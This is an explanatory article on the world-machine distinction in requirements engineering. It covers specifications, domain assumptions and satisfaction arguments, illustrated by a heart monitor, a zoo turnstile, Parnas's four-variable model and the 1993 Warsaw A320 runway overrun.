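# The world-machine distinction and failures from wrong domain assumptions

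## Requirements about the world and specifications of the machine

The world-machine distinction comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a computer system is for. Customers want something to be true in the world, such as that a lift comes when a passenger calls it, or that a theatre never sells the same seat twice. A programmer can only decide what the computer does where it connects to the world, at a sensor, a switch or a screen. Whether customers get what they want therefore depends as much on facts about the world that nobody programs as it does on the code. If the developers are wrong about one of those facts, the software can meet its specification exactly and still not give the customer what they wanted.

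In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), Michael Jackson, the British software developer who did more than anyone to work out the distinction, separated this kind of failure from programming errors. He wrote that the results may be disastrous even when the hardware performs correctly and the program satisfies its specification. He blamed faulty requirements engineering, in which people had misidentified the requirements, expressed them imprecisely, or reasoned badly about the environment.

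### A monitor for a stopped heart

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000), by Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, gives a small example. A hospital wants a nurse to get a warning when a patient's heart stops. It has a computer that can detect sound from the patient's chest through a sensor and switch on a buzzer.

The computer in this equipment receives a sound level and controls a buzzer, but it cannot detect a heartbeat or a nurse. It therefore relies on two assumptions about the hospital: when the heart stops, the sound from the chest falls below a certain threshold, and a nurse is always close enough to hear the buzzer. A program that sounds the buzzer whenever the level drops below the threshold meets the hospital's requirement if both assumptions are true, but not if either is false, even though the program has no bugs. For example, a ventilator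 beside the bed might keep the sound level up after the heart has stopped, or the nurse might be at the far end of the ward.

Gunter and colleagues classify the events and states in such an example, which they call phenomena, by which side controls them and whether the other side can observe them.

| | Under the world's control | Under the machine's control |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible to both sides** | Sound from the patient's chest | The buzzer |
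| **Hidden from the other side** | The patient's heartbeat; the nurse | The computer's stored record of the sensor data |

The hospital wants a connection between the heartbeat and the nurse, which are both in the same cell of the table and hidden from the machine. Jackson thought this was typical, because customers usually care about things that are connected to the computer only through a chain of causes. The computer's stored data are hidden from the world outside the machine, and matter to the programmer but not to anyone on the ward.

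A visible, or shared, phenomenon is one event or state that belongs to both the world and the machine. When a lift controller turns on the motor, the programmer and the switch manufacturer may name what happens differently, but in Jackson's account it is the same event. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, add that the machine must also have access to whatever distinguishes one event from another. If a turnstile sent an identical signal for a coin and for a push on the barrier, the controlling computer would take part in both events but could not tell them apart. The monitor has the same problem if a loose sensor and a stopped heart produce the same reading, because no program could separate them from that reading alone.

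Jackson and Zave hold that either the world or the machine controls each phenomenon, but never both. For example, only the machine can sound the buzzer, and the machine cannot set the level of sound in the patient's chest.

### The terms

A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world once the machine is in place. In this example, the requirement is that a nurse gets a warning when the patient's heart stops. One can write this requirement without mentioning a computer, and a hospital could meet it without one by keeping a nurse at every bedside.

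A specification is a statement of how the machine must behave, expressed only in terms of shared phenomena, for example that the buzzer sounds when the chest sound falls below the threshold. A domain assumption is a statement about the world that the design relies on and that must hold whatever the machine does. The literature also uses "domain knowledge", "domain property" and "environment assertion" for much the same thing. The requirement is usually written R, the specification S and the domain assumptions W (for "world"), and the aim is that W and S together guarantee R.

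Jackson and Zave chose the word "machine" because "system" can mean the computer and its software, those plus the equipment they touch, or all of that plus the users. Where the machine ends depends on the task. Jackson notes that for people writing an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer belong to the environment. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, an appreciation of Jackson's work, suggests counting sensors and other devices as part of the machine early in a project and narrowing the term to the software later. If the monitor's software alone counts as the machine, "the sensor reports the chest sound accurately" becomes another domain assumption that somebody has to check.

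Confining the specification to shared phenomena lets programmers judge their program without studying hospitals, and lets the people who do study hospitals reason about the machine without reading code. Jackson regarded this division of labour as the practical point of having a specification. The drawback is that a programmer who works faithfully from the monitor's specification has no occasion to notice that the night shift is short of nurses.

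### Wishes and facts

Jackson borrowed two terms from grammar to keep assumptions and requirements apart. In an example from his 1995 book, "You sing" is in the indicative mood and asserts a fact, while "May you sing!" is in the optative mood and expresses a wish (quoted in Verhoeff's 2003 selection, *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*). Domain assumptions are indicative because they describe how the world is regardless of the machine, whereas requirements and specifications are optative because they describe what people want the machine to bring about.

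Jackson says that both kinds of statement describe the same period, when the machine is installed and running, because a new machine usually changes its surroundings. So the assumption about the nurse is a prediction about a ward that has a buzzer, where staff may come to trust the buzzer and wander further away than they used to. Jackson lists human habits among the things that are notoriously hard to predict, and if the prediction is wrong, the engineers are relying on a false assumption.

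Mixing the moods hides assumptions. A project document might contain the sentence "When the heart stops, the chest sound drops below the threshold, the buzzer sounds and the nurse hears it." Every verb is in the present tense, so the sentence reads like a description of a finished product, but a programmer can only make the buzzer sound. The drop in chest sound is a claim about bodies and acoustics, which someone ought to check with a cardiologist. Whether the nurse hears the buzzer depends on the staff rota. If the programmers receive the whole sentence, they will build the part they can, and quite possibly nobody will check the rest. If someone has to list "the chest sound drops" separately, as something already true, a colleague can ask how anyone knows.

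Jackson and Zave gave more mundane reasons for never mixing moods within one description. They did not want to depend on verb forms, which are unreliable in English and missing from many formal languages. The mood of a description also changes when a project succeeds, because what was wished for is now true, and every optative sentence would have to be rewritten as a statement of fact. They therefore kept each description entirely in one mood and marked the mood with a label outside the text, such as IND1 or OPT1.

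Van Lamsweerde's test is that people can negotiate or weaken a statement of what they want, but not a statement of what is the case. The hospital might accept a warning within a minute instead of ten seconds, but it cannot negotiate how much noise a stopped heart makes.

By that test, the monitor's two assumptions differ in kind. The nurse's presence is what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, since it prescribes behaviour that the machine cannot enforce and somebody else must, perhaps through a written procedure. The fall in chest sound is descriptive. He would call it a domain property if a law of nature guaranteed it, and a domain hypothesis if it might sometimes fail. Zave and Jackson put all of this under descriptive domain knowledge. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) records this difference in its classification of statements.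 The disagreement is partly about terminology, because on either account the program cannot make the assumption true. Van Lamsweerde's finer classification is still useful because an expectation identifies a person, here a ward manager, who has to do something about it.

### Saying what the words refer to

Sorting statements by mood does not help much if readers disagree about what the statements mean. For each basic term Jackson and Zave therefore want a designation, an informal rule for recognising the phenomenon that the term stands for. One of Jackson's examples is

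Mother(x, y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y.

The left side of the rule is a formal term that can be used in logical reasoning. The right side is ordinary English that a person uses to decide whether the term applies. If the right side were "x is the mother of y", readers couldn't tell whether it covered stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Natural mother" would still leave it unclear whether surrogate mothers counted. Jackson concedes that no such rule is perfect, because the physical world is not a formal system. He asks only that the rule be good enough for as long as the machine is in use. For example, "b is a bird" is precise enough for software in a children's zoo but far too imprecise for the study of evolution.

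In the monitor example, "the heart stops" needs a designation. A heart can quiver without pumping blood, or show electrical activity when there is no pulse. The hospital must decide which of these states should bring a nurse, and that decision affects whether the assumption about chest sound is true.

Jackson connects a missing designation with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was required to show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson thinks the lack of an explicit rule for "valve shut" made the mistake easy, and he counts the misleading indicator as a contributory cause of the accident. It is harder to know whether writing the rule down would have led someone to catch the error.

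Designations also expose assumptions that a single word can hide. Suppose a warehouse runs an inventory program. Jackson defines the expected stock at a given time as the sum of all earlier movements, with receipts positive and issues negative. This is a definition, so no observation could refute it. The actual stock is the number of items in the building, which somebody can count, and it needs its own designation. A developer who writes "stock" for both assumes, without noticing, that the two figures are always equal. That is a claim about the world, that there is no theft and nothing evaporates.

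### The confusion behind the distinction

Jackson argued as early as 1978 that requirements should describe the real world. According to van Lamsweerde, the field stayed confused for years afterwards. Researchers kept producing new diagram notations and specification languages, but it was often unclear whether a diagram showed objects in the software or their counterparts outside it, and whether it described a fact or a wish. In *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, Easterbrook (2004) points out a weakness in the popular rule that requirements describe what a system does and designs describe how, which is that the same description can be a "how" at one level of analysis and a "what" at another.

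In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Pamela Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basics such as control and the refinement of requirements. Their joint papers began in the early 1990s. In his conference keynote *The World and the Machine*, Jackson (1995) told software developers that they had to attend to both the machine and the world in which it serves a purpose. He said that failing to balance the two had helped to divide researchers and practitioners. Zave and Jackson's "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997) then set out the full framework. Zave says its message is that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". David Parnas and colleagues had independently developed a closely related model, which relates quantities in the environment to the software's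 inputs and outputs.

The vocabulary is still in use. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for students, takes its definitions from "Four Dark Corners". *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same three kinds of statement to machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from data and so depends on unstated assumptions about that data and the conditions of use. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) credits Jackson with a clear account of the world around the machine but objects to his later term "problem domain", because readers can confuse it with domain knowledge. Easterbrook thinks that separating the problem from its solution is worthwhile but that nobody fully manages it, partly because a new system changes the problem its builders set out to solve.

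### Verification and validation

The distinction also gives precise meanings to "verification" and "validation", which are easy to confuse. Verification checks the machine against its specification. For the monitor, a tester could play sounds of various levels into the sensor and see whether the buzzer goes off below the threshold, without involving a patient or a nurse. Validation checks whether the result meets the need in the world, which requires learning about hearts and hospital wards.

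Easterbrook breaks verification and validation into two questions each. For verification, he asks whether the program satisfies its specification, and whether the specification would satisfy the requirement if the domain assumptions held. He argues that if the documents are precise enough, both answers are objective and a computer could in principle produce them. In practice, people seldom write requirements and assumptions that precisely, so they check the link from specification to requirement by hand, if at all. For validation, he asks whether the engineers have found and understood all the relevant requirements, and whether they have done the same for all the relevant facts about the domain. These answers are matters of judgement, because they depend on facts about the world that people may disagree about.

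Easterbrook's example is a door lock with a password. The requirement is that only authorised people get into the building, but the machine cannot detect who is authorised. It receives only what someone types. The designers therefore assume that authorised people will remember their passwords and keep them secret. The lock may work well in an office. In a care home, where residents forget and share their passwords, it could fail entirely, even though the software is the same and would pass the same verification tests in both buildings. Designers may still choose to rely on an assumption that they know people can violate, but this limits where the lock is fit for use. Easterbrook gives this as one reason to write domain assumptions down, so that whoever installs the lock next can see what it depends on.

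## Deriving a specification and proving it sufficient

Once engineers have listed their domain assumptions, they can work backwards from what the customer wants to what the machine must do, then check that this is enough to meet those needs. Jackson and Zave did this for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. Their specification contains a number that is correct only while a piece of hydraulic equipment stays in good condition.

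### The turnstile

To enter a zoo through a turnstile, a visitor puts a coin in a slot and pushes a rotating barrier to an intermediate position. The barrier then keeps turning by itself until it returns to its starting position, pushing the visitor into the zoo. A lock can stop people from pushing the barrier that far, but it cannot keep them out once they have done so. The zoo has already chosen the turnstile, and the remaining job is to write its control software.

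The computer receives a signal for every coin and every push, and it sends signals that lock and unlock the barrier. It cannot detect an entry, which happens when a visitor pushes the barrier all the way. Visitors control the coins, the pushes and the entries. The computer can prevent a push, and so the entry that would follow, by locking the barrier, but it cannot stop a visitor from inserting a coin or make a visitor insert one.

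Choosing these events sets the project's scope. Otherwise somebody might ask whether the real requirement was the zoo's profitability, and whether the developers should recommend free entry or the sale of the land. But a person who climbs the fence has not "entered" in the defined sense, so the turnstile could meet its requirement even if half the visitors came over the fence. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of university lecture slides, uses a similar turnstile but requires that nobody enter a public park without paying. That requirement depends on extra assumptions that the fence is too tall to jump over and too deep to burrow under, the power is always on, and the coin slot never fills up.

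The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments and that anyone who has paid be allowed in. It does not require payments and entries to alternate, because a teacher may prefer to insert thirty coins and then send the whole class through.

### Three rules for a specification

Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must satisfy before it can serve as a specification:

- It mentions only phenomena that the machine shares with the world.
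- It constrains only phenomena that the machine controls, so that the programmer does not have to reason about the world to make something happen or to stop it.
- It expresses every constraint in terms of what has already happened, so that the machine can decide what to do without knowing the future.

The requirement that entries never exceed payments breaks all of these rules. Entries are not shared with the machine. Making people pay would keep entries from exceeding payments, but visitors control the coins. The requirement must also hold after each event, so before acting the machine would have to work out whether entries would then exceed payments.

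The zoo's other requirement is impossible to meet literally, because a visitor who has paid may be stuck behind other people or a police cordon, or may refuse to push the barrier. Jackson and Zave take it to mean that the machine will not prevent the visitor from entering. They leave even this weaker version in ordinary English until they have worked out what it means for the lock.

### From entries to locks

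Facts about the turnstile close the gap. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, because nobody can enter without pushing and the next visitor cannot push until the last one is inside. At any moment, therefore,

pushes − 1 ≤ entries ≤ pushes.

If the machine stops pushes from exceeding coins, entries cannot exceed coins either. This condition mentions only pushes and coins, which the machine can count. It is slightly stricter than what the zoo wanted, because it also rules out the state in which someone has pushed without paying but has not yet entered. Jackson and Zave point out that the extra strictness is unavoidable, because after an unpaid push the machine can neither stop the entry nor produce a coin.

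The machine still does not control pushes, so the derivation needs a fact about the lock. If the machine's signals alternate between unlock and lock, starting with unlock, a push can happen only after an unlock and before the next lock. Jackson and Zave did not know what the turnstile would do if the signals failed to alternate. It might ignore the extra signal, break, or stay open permanently. They left that case out of their description of the turnstile and required in the specification that the signals alternate, so that the machine would never cause it.

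What else the machine must do depends on whether the turnstile is locked and whether a coin is in credit, meaning that there have been more coins than pushes.

| | No coin in credit | Coin in credit |
|---|---|---|
| **Locked** | Do not unlock | Unlock within 250 ms |
| **Unlocked** | Lock within 760 ms | Do not lock |

A programmer can implement this table, because the machine can count coins and pushes and it controls the lock.

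The 250 ms limit is a judgement about how long a paying visitor should have to wait, and the zoo could change it. The 760 ms limit comes from the turnstile's hydraulic damping, which slows the barrier so that at least 750 ms pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 ms between that entry and the next push. The turnstile becomes "unlocked with no coin in credit" when a visitor's push uses up the last coin. The next push cannot come for at least 750 + 10 = 760 ms, so the machine has that long to lock the turnstile.

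Researchers often avoid such calculations by assuming that a machine always reacts before the next event. Jackson and Zave wanted the exact limit because a machine that waits is better than one that locks immediately. If another visitor inserts a coin during the 760 ms, the machine does not need to lock at all and the turnstile runs more smoothly. For simplicity, they ignored the time an electrical signal takes to travel. If the delay were significant, they would treat the wiring as part of the world, and the machine would have to send its lock signal that much earlier.

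The facts about alternation, locking and timing and the rules for the machine are together meant to imply both of the zoo's requirements. Jackson and Zave concede that their steps are too informal to be a proof, especially for the requirement that paying visitors can get in.

Engineers derive time limits for real equipment in the same way. The *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses the example of an infant incubator's thermostat, which has 6 seconds to switch the heater on or off. Lempia and Miller assume that a closed incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F per minute, so in 6 seconds the temperature changes by no more than 0.1°F, which is the accuracy they require of the temperature sensor. The handbook prints this reasoning next to the number, so readers can see that the limit depends on the incubator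 being closed, which they couldn't tell from the number alone. If a nurse opens the incubator and the air cools three times as fast, the temperature can fall by 0.3°F before the heater responds.

### A worn damper

Suppose the turnstile's damping wears out, so that visitors get through 400 ms after pushing instead of 750. The unchanged software still waits 700 ms before locking, as the specification allows, to give the next visitor time to pay.

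Ann pays and pushes the barrier. She is inside 400 ms later, and the next person can push from 410 ms onwards. Ben, who has not paid, pushes at 500 ms. When the machine's 700 ms are up, the barrier is already carrying Ben in, so it is too late to keep him out. The zoo ends up with two entries and one payment, even though the machine has satisfied every rule in the table.

The specification is also little help after Ben's push. Jackson and Zave's rule for locking applies when pushes equal coins, but there are now more pushes than coins, which their assumptions had made impossible. A programmer who tested for exact equality might cancel the pending lock and leave the turnstile open. If the program does lock at 700 ms and a third visitor, Cara, inserts a coin, there are two coins and two pushes, so under the specification the machine must not unlock. Total entries equal total payments again,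 but Cara has paid for Ben's entry and cannot get in.

If anyone had measured the worn damper, the same derivation would have given the correct limit of 400 + 10 = 410 ms. A machine that locked 100 ms after each push would have worked correctly despite the wear, and no one would have noticed. But on every busy day when the damper was in good order, it would also have locked and unlocked more often than necessary. In choosing between 100 and 700 ms, the designers are partly deciding how much to rely on the damper.

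### The satisfaction argument

Requirements engineers call the reasoning from W and S to R a satisfaction argument. In van Lamsweerde's example, software must release a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises. The software cannot detect engine speed directly, so it reads one variable and, when that variable is "up", sets a second variable to "off". If the first variable is "up" exactly when the engine speed is rising, and the brake releases exactly when the second variable is "off", then replacing each software term with its physical counterpart turns the specification into the requirement. Each "exactly when" is a domain assumption, one about a sensor and the other about an actuator, the device that moves the brake. The result can serve as a step in a longer argument that the brake releases when the driver wants to move away, which needs further assumptions about pedals and drivers.

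Godfrey and colleagues use traffic lights to show what to do when such an argument fails. The specification is that two crossing roads never have a green light at the same time, and the requirement is that their traffic does not collide. The requirement does not follow from the specification, because drivers can ignore a red light. They list three possible faults: the requirement is unreasonable, the machine does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the world. Adding the assumption that drivers obey the law and that cars work completes the argument. A more powerful machine, such as one that raised steel walls across the road at every red light, would also complete it, although it would still need electricity. Adding an assumption is much cheaper than building steel walls, so a team that is short of money will be tempted to add the assumption.

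This temptation is one reason to check the assumptions as well as the argument. Van Lamsweerde's definition of a satisfaction argument requires all the premises to be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Gunter and colleagues turned this condition into separate obligations. Here h stands for the phenomena hidden from the machine, such as entries, v for the visible ones that the world controls, such as coins, and s for the signals that the machine controls.

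*Adequacy.* For all h, v and s: W ∧ S ⇒ R.

In every situation where the domain assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement is met.

*Consistency of W.* For some h, v and s: W.

At least one situation makes all the domain assumptions true together.

*Relative consistency* requires that, for every v, if W holds for some h and s, then S holds for some s, and for every s that satisfies S, W holds for some h.

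The specification allows at least one response to every input the world can supply, and every response it allows is physically possible. The specification for the hospital's heart monitor would allow no response if it required the buzzer to be on and off at the same time, and only an impossible response if it required a sound louder than the buzzer can make.

The turnstile does not fit relative consistency neatly. W allows two pushes after a single coin, since the machine might have left the barrier open. But the purpose of S is to make the second push impossible, so no response that S allows is compatible with it. Applying the formula to the complete record of a day would therefore reject a good specification. One has to apply it at each moment instead, checking whether S allows a next step that the turnstile can carry out, given everything that has happened so far.

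### The buyer and the seller

Gunter and colleagues divide the obligations between a buyer and a seller, with the specification as the contract between them. The buyer is responsible for adequacy, for the consistency of W and for relative consistency. The seller has to supply a program that meets S. Let P stand for the program together with the computer it runs on, and t for the internal states that only the machine can observe. The seller's obligation is then:

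For every v: if (for some s: S), then (for some s and t: P) and (for every s and t: P ⇒ S).

Whenever the specification allows a response, the program must produce one, and it must produce only responses that the specification allows. Neither W nor R appears in the formula, so the seller doesn't need to know anything about the zoo.

The buyer's final goal is W ∧ P ⇒ R: the actual program brings about the requirement in any world where the assumptions hold. The published article appears to swap two formula numbers when it states which formulas follow from which, so the steps are worth checking. In any situation where W and P are both true, the input is one that the world can supply, so by relative consistency S allows some response to it. The seller's obligation therefore applies, and because P is true, S is also true. R then follows by adequacy.

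The weaker conclusion that the program always has a response and never attempts an impossible one requires relative consistency and the seller's obligation, but not adequacy. Neither derivation uses the consistency of W, but the buyer still needs it, because adequacy and relative consistency would both hold automatically if no situation satisfied W. When W is consistent and relative consistency holds, at least one situation satisfies both W and S, so adequacy is not vacuous.

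With the worn damper, the seller has kept the contract, but the zoo's assumption is false. The seller can also break the contract without anyone getting in free, as when the machine locks after 800 ms and a stiff new damper takes 900 ms.

The division makes the buyer responsible for facts about the world, but the buyer may not know them. A zoo is unlikely to know how long its barrier takes to turn. In Jackson and Zave's example, the figures of 750 and 10 ms come from further investigation of the turnstile during the derivation, and the manufacturer would probably know best how fast the damping wears. Somebody has to give whoever writes W this information. Strunk, Furia and colleagues make a related criticism in *The Engineering Roles of Requirements and Specification*. They object that the model separates requirements from specifications without explaining how this helps assure that a system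 is valid, and they propose splitting validation into two steps that people can carry out separately.

### Proofs that hold for no reason

Logicians call an "if … then" statement vacuously true when its "if" part is never true. Adequacy is an "if … then" statement, so a team can prove it by accident if its assumptions cannot all be true together.

Checking the consistency of W catches only the worst cases. Suppose someone copies two statements from the zoo's files into W. The first, that an entry comes at least 750 ms after a push, is correct. The second, that every push leads to an entry within 500 ms, comes from the brochure for a faster model. No sequence of events that includes a push can satisfy both, but W is still consistent because a day on which nobody touches the turnstile satisfies them.

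The other obligations hold as well. Relative consistency concerns only the inputs that W allows, which now include no pushes. Adequacy holds because a zoo with no pushes has no entries, and zero never exceeds the number of coins. Even a machine that unlocked the turnstile in the morning and never locked it again would pass, because the proof, though free of errors, would apply only to a zoo that nobody enters.

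A reviewer could find the mistake by trying to describe one ordinary visitor, who pays, pushes and enters, in a way that satisfies every assumption. This is a stronger test than looking for any situation that satisfies them, because the reviewer knows that such visits will happen.

### The four-variable model

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, set out Parnas's related model in ordinary engineering mathematics. According to Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, engineers used it as early as 1978 to specify the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft, and in the 1990s to redesign the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear power plant in Ontario. Lempia and Miller also build on the model.

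The model has four kinds of quantity that vary over time, and five relations that connect them. For the incubator, the *monitored* quantity is the air temperature, and the *input* is the number the thermometer puts in the computer's register. The *output* is the value the software puts in another register, and the *controlled* quantity is whether the heater is on.

| Relation | Connects | Describes |
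|---|---|---|
| NAT | Monitored and controlled | What nature and existing equipment allow |
| REQ | Monitored and controlled | What people want |
| IN | Monitored and input | What the sensors do |
| SOF | Input and output | What the software does |
| OUT | Output and controlled | What the output devices do |

Parnas and Madey use relations, which can pair one value with several others, because no thermometer is exact and most customers will tolerate small errors. Their test for acceptable software is that, for all values of the four quantities,

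NAT ∧ IN ∧ SOF ∧ OUT ⇒ REQ.

This has the same form as W ∧ S ⇒ R. REQ is the requirement, and NAT, IN and OUT are domain assumptions. The machine is the software alone, as van Lamsweerde notes, so the sensors and output devices belong to the world. The model does not need a separate specification, because any SOF that passes the test is acceptable. The model also makes it clearer where an assumption has failed. If the damper wears, NAT is false, and if a dirty contact stops the computer from registering some pushes, IN is false. Jackson and Zave's turnstile example cannot represent the dirty contact, because they treat the push and its signal as a single event.

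Parnas and Madey knew that their test accepts any software behaviour when NAT, IN or OUT is false. They considered this reasonable when a device has broken, because nobody can expect software to meet the full requirement with a broken sensor. They therefore propose adding "fail-soft" versions of the formula, which assume less about the devices and require less of the software, and requiring the software to satisfy every version. For the turnstile, one version might assume only that 400 ms pass between a push and an entry, and require that no more than one person gets in free before the barrier locks. Anyone who tried to prove this version would have discovered that the specification had no rule for what to do when pushes exceed coins.

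### Software that passes because it is impossible

Fail-soft versions help when a device breaks, but the test can also approve bad software when every device works. Gunter and colleagues gave a counterexample in which all of Parnas and Madey's conditions hold only because nothing can satisfy the premises. A simple case of the same kind involves a valve that must deliver whatever flow of water an operator requests:

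- NAT: the request m is between 1 and 10 litres per second, and the flow c is never negative.
- REQ: c = m.
- IN: i = m.
- OUT: c = o.

The correct program is o = i. Suppose the programmer makes a sign error and writes o = −i. Then IN, SOF and OUT together give c = −m, a negative flow, which NAT rules out. No values of m, i, o and c satisfy all the premises, so the implication is vacuously true and the faulty program counts as acceptable.

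Parnas and Madey have a separate check that the requirement is feasible. REQ must cover every request that can occur and allow at least one physically possible flow for each. The valve example passes this check too, because c = m is always possible. A real valve that received the command −5 would still do something, perhaps stay shut or jam, and the operator would get no water. OUT describes the valve correctly for sensible commands, but the faulty program never sends one. Checking relative consistency would have revealed the error, because the program's only response cannot be carried out in the world.

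Patcas and colleagues found that the test also passes software that sometimes produces no usable result, and they credit Gunter and colleagues with pointing out a similar problem. In their example, a converter turns a voltage between 0 and 5 V into a whole number from 0 to 255, and the software has to double it. The voltage never exceeds 2.49 V, so the designers store the doubled number in 8 bits, which can hold values up to 255. But the converter is accurate only to within 0.02 V. At 2.49 V it may produce 126, 127 or 128, which double to 252, 254 and 256. The last does not fit, so the program either stops with an error or produces a wrong value. The formula contains no pair of values for a run that yields no valid output, so the software passes based on the other two readings alone. By the same reasoning, software that never produces output satisfies every requirement.

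They call such a test "angelic" because it assumes that a good outcome will happen whenever one is possible. Their replacement, a "demonic" test, assumes that anything that can go wrong will. For every situation the requirement covers, the system must produce a result, and every result it might produce must be acceptable. They argue that this suits the safety-critical equipment for which engineers have mostly used the model. The demonic test rejects the 8-bit program because one possible reading leads to an overflow. It also rejects the program with the sign error because no valid flow results.

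Engineers can use the stricter test before writing a program to check whether a suitable one could exist. The sensors must give some reading in every situation that the requirement covers. For each reading, there must be a command whose every possible effect is acceptable in every situation that could have produced that reading. With the same converter, a reading of 127 could come from 2.47, 2.49 or 2.51 V. If the requirement calls for a different result at each of those voltages, no program can meet it, because the program receives the same number in all three cases. The engineers would have to buy a better converter or widen the tolerance in the requirement. Patcas and colleagues used their conditions to work out the tolerances needed for a computer that monitors pressure in a nuclear plant's shutdown system.

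## How a false assumption defeats software that meets its specification

When a domain assumption is false, as with the zoo's worn damper, the requirement can fail even though the machine meets its specification, S. Checking the program against S cannot reveal the fault, because the check takes S as correct. The turnstile program would get the same test results with a worn damper as with a new one, and a complete proof that it meets S would not reveal the wear either, so someone has to measure the damper.

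A false assumption may also be harmless for a long time. If nobody is waiting behind a paying visitor, the zoo loses nothing, and a manager who looks only at ticket revenue has no reason to suspect the damper. So years of trouble-free service are weaker evidence for an assumption than they seem.

### Where the chain breaks, and how

Designers make three kinds of assumption about the world. They assume that a sensor reading corresponds to some fact, as the heart monitor's designers did with chest sound. They assume that a command or a movement of the equipment has a certain physical effect, such as a lock signal holding the barrier shut. Where people are involved, designers also assume that someone will respond to an alert, as the nurse should to the buzzer.

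How an assumption came to be false affects who could have caught it. Some assumptions are false from the start, like the zoo's figure, which came from the brochure for a faster turnstile. Others were true until something changed, as when the damper wore out or when the Ariane 5 rocket flew with software written for its predecessor's trajectory. It also matters whether anyone knew the correct fact. An engineer may know it without it ever reaching the specification, as happened with a misleading signal from the Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors, or nobody may have thought to ask. These descriptions can overlap, since an assumption may be false from the start while somebody in another department knows that it is false.

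### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 carrying 70 people ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two people. The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

The flight arrived from Frankfurt as a weather front crossed the airport, and the crew heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can take away an aircraft's lift close to the ground. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, explains in notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that pilots often respond by flying faster, to have speed in reserve. If the expected loss of speed doesn't come, they land fast, with the wings still holding up much of the aircraft's weight.

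The normal approach speed for this aircraft's weight was 130 knots, but it crossed the 50-foot mark at almost 159. The report puts the excess at about 20 knots in one place and 30 in another, but its own figures give 29. The control tower had reported a partial headwind, but the wind had turned, and at touchdown there was an 18-knot tailwind, well above the limit of 10. The aircraft's ground speed was 170 knots.

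The pilot landed with the right wing low because of a crosswind. The right main wheels touched down first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes at once, found they did nothing, and asked the other pilot to help.

An A320 slows down on a runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forwards. Each of these systems worked only under certain conditions, which the computer detected through sensors on the main landing gear, the two sets of wheels under the wings.

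| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, or wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer works out |

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg. The sensors did not register the left leg as down until nine seconds after the first touch, when the aircraft had used another 755 m of runway and had 1,275 m left. The spoilers were fully out two seconds later, the wheel brakes began to work after about four seconds, and the reversers reached full power after five. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 m further on. The captain in command, who was checking the other pilot's flying from the right-hand seat,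 died in the impact. A passenger with a broken back and broken hands, who probably could not get up, died of carbon monoxide poisoning when smoke filled the cabin. The other 63 passengers escaped.

### Why the signals did not come

Clive Leyman, a visiting professor at City University in London with earlier connections to Airbus, reconstructed the landing numerically in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both shock absorbers. Even with the wings level, the devices would have been delayed about four seconds, until the aircraft had slowed to about 143 knots.

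The computer kept the spoilers shut because the wings' lift held the load on the wheels below the level needed to open them. Opening the spoilers would have removed that lift and helped to create the load.

The spoilers' other condition, fast-turning wheels, was not met either. Several millimetres of water covered the runway, three of the four main tyres were considerably worn, and the tyres were lightly loaded. In those circumstances tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water instead of rolling.

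The spoiler logic fits the terms W, S and R. Let G mean that the aircraft is on the ground, C that both shock absorbers are compressed, and T that the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots.

- R: the pilots can use the spoilers if and only if G.
- S: the computer releases the spoilers, once the pilots have selected them, if and only if C or T.
- W: G if and only if C or T.

W contains two assumptions. The first is that an aircraft is on the ground if its shock absorbers are compressed or its wheels are spinning fast. This assumption keeps the spoilers shut in the air, and it held throughout the landing at Warsaw. The second is that an aircraft on the ground always has compressed shock absorbers or fast-spinning wheels. This was false for about nine seconds of the landing.

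An engineer testing the computer could have fed it the same signals it received at Warsaw, which showed one leg extended and the wheels turning slowly. S requires the spoilers to stay shut in that case, so the computer would have passed.

The pilots wanted to slow down from the moment they felt the wheels touch. The Main Commission thinks that this first contact gave the crew a false impression that both main legs were down. One could argue that the aircraft was not properly on the ground until the left wheels were down, and define G to mean that both main legs are carrying weight. W would then be nearly true by definition, but R would no longer be what the pilots wanted.

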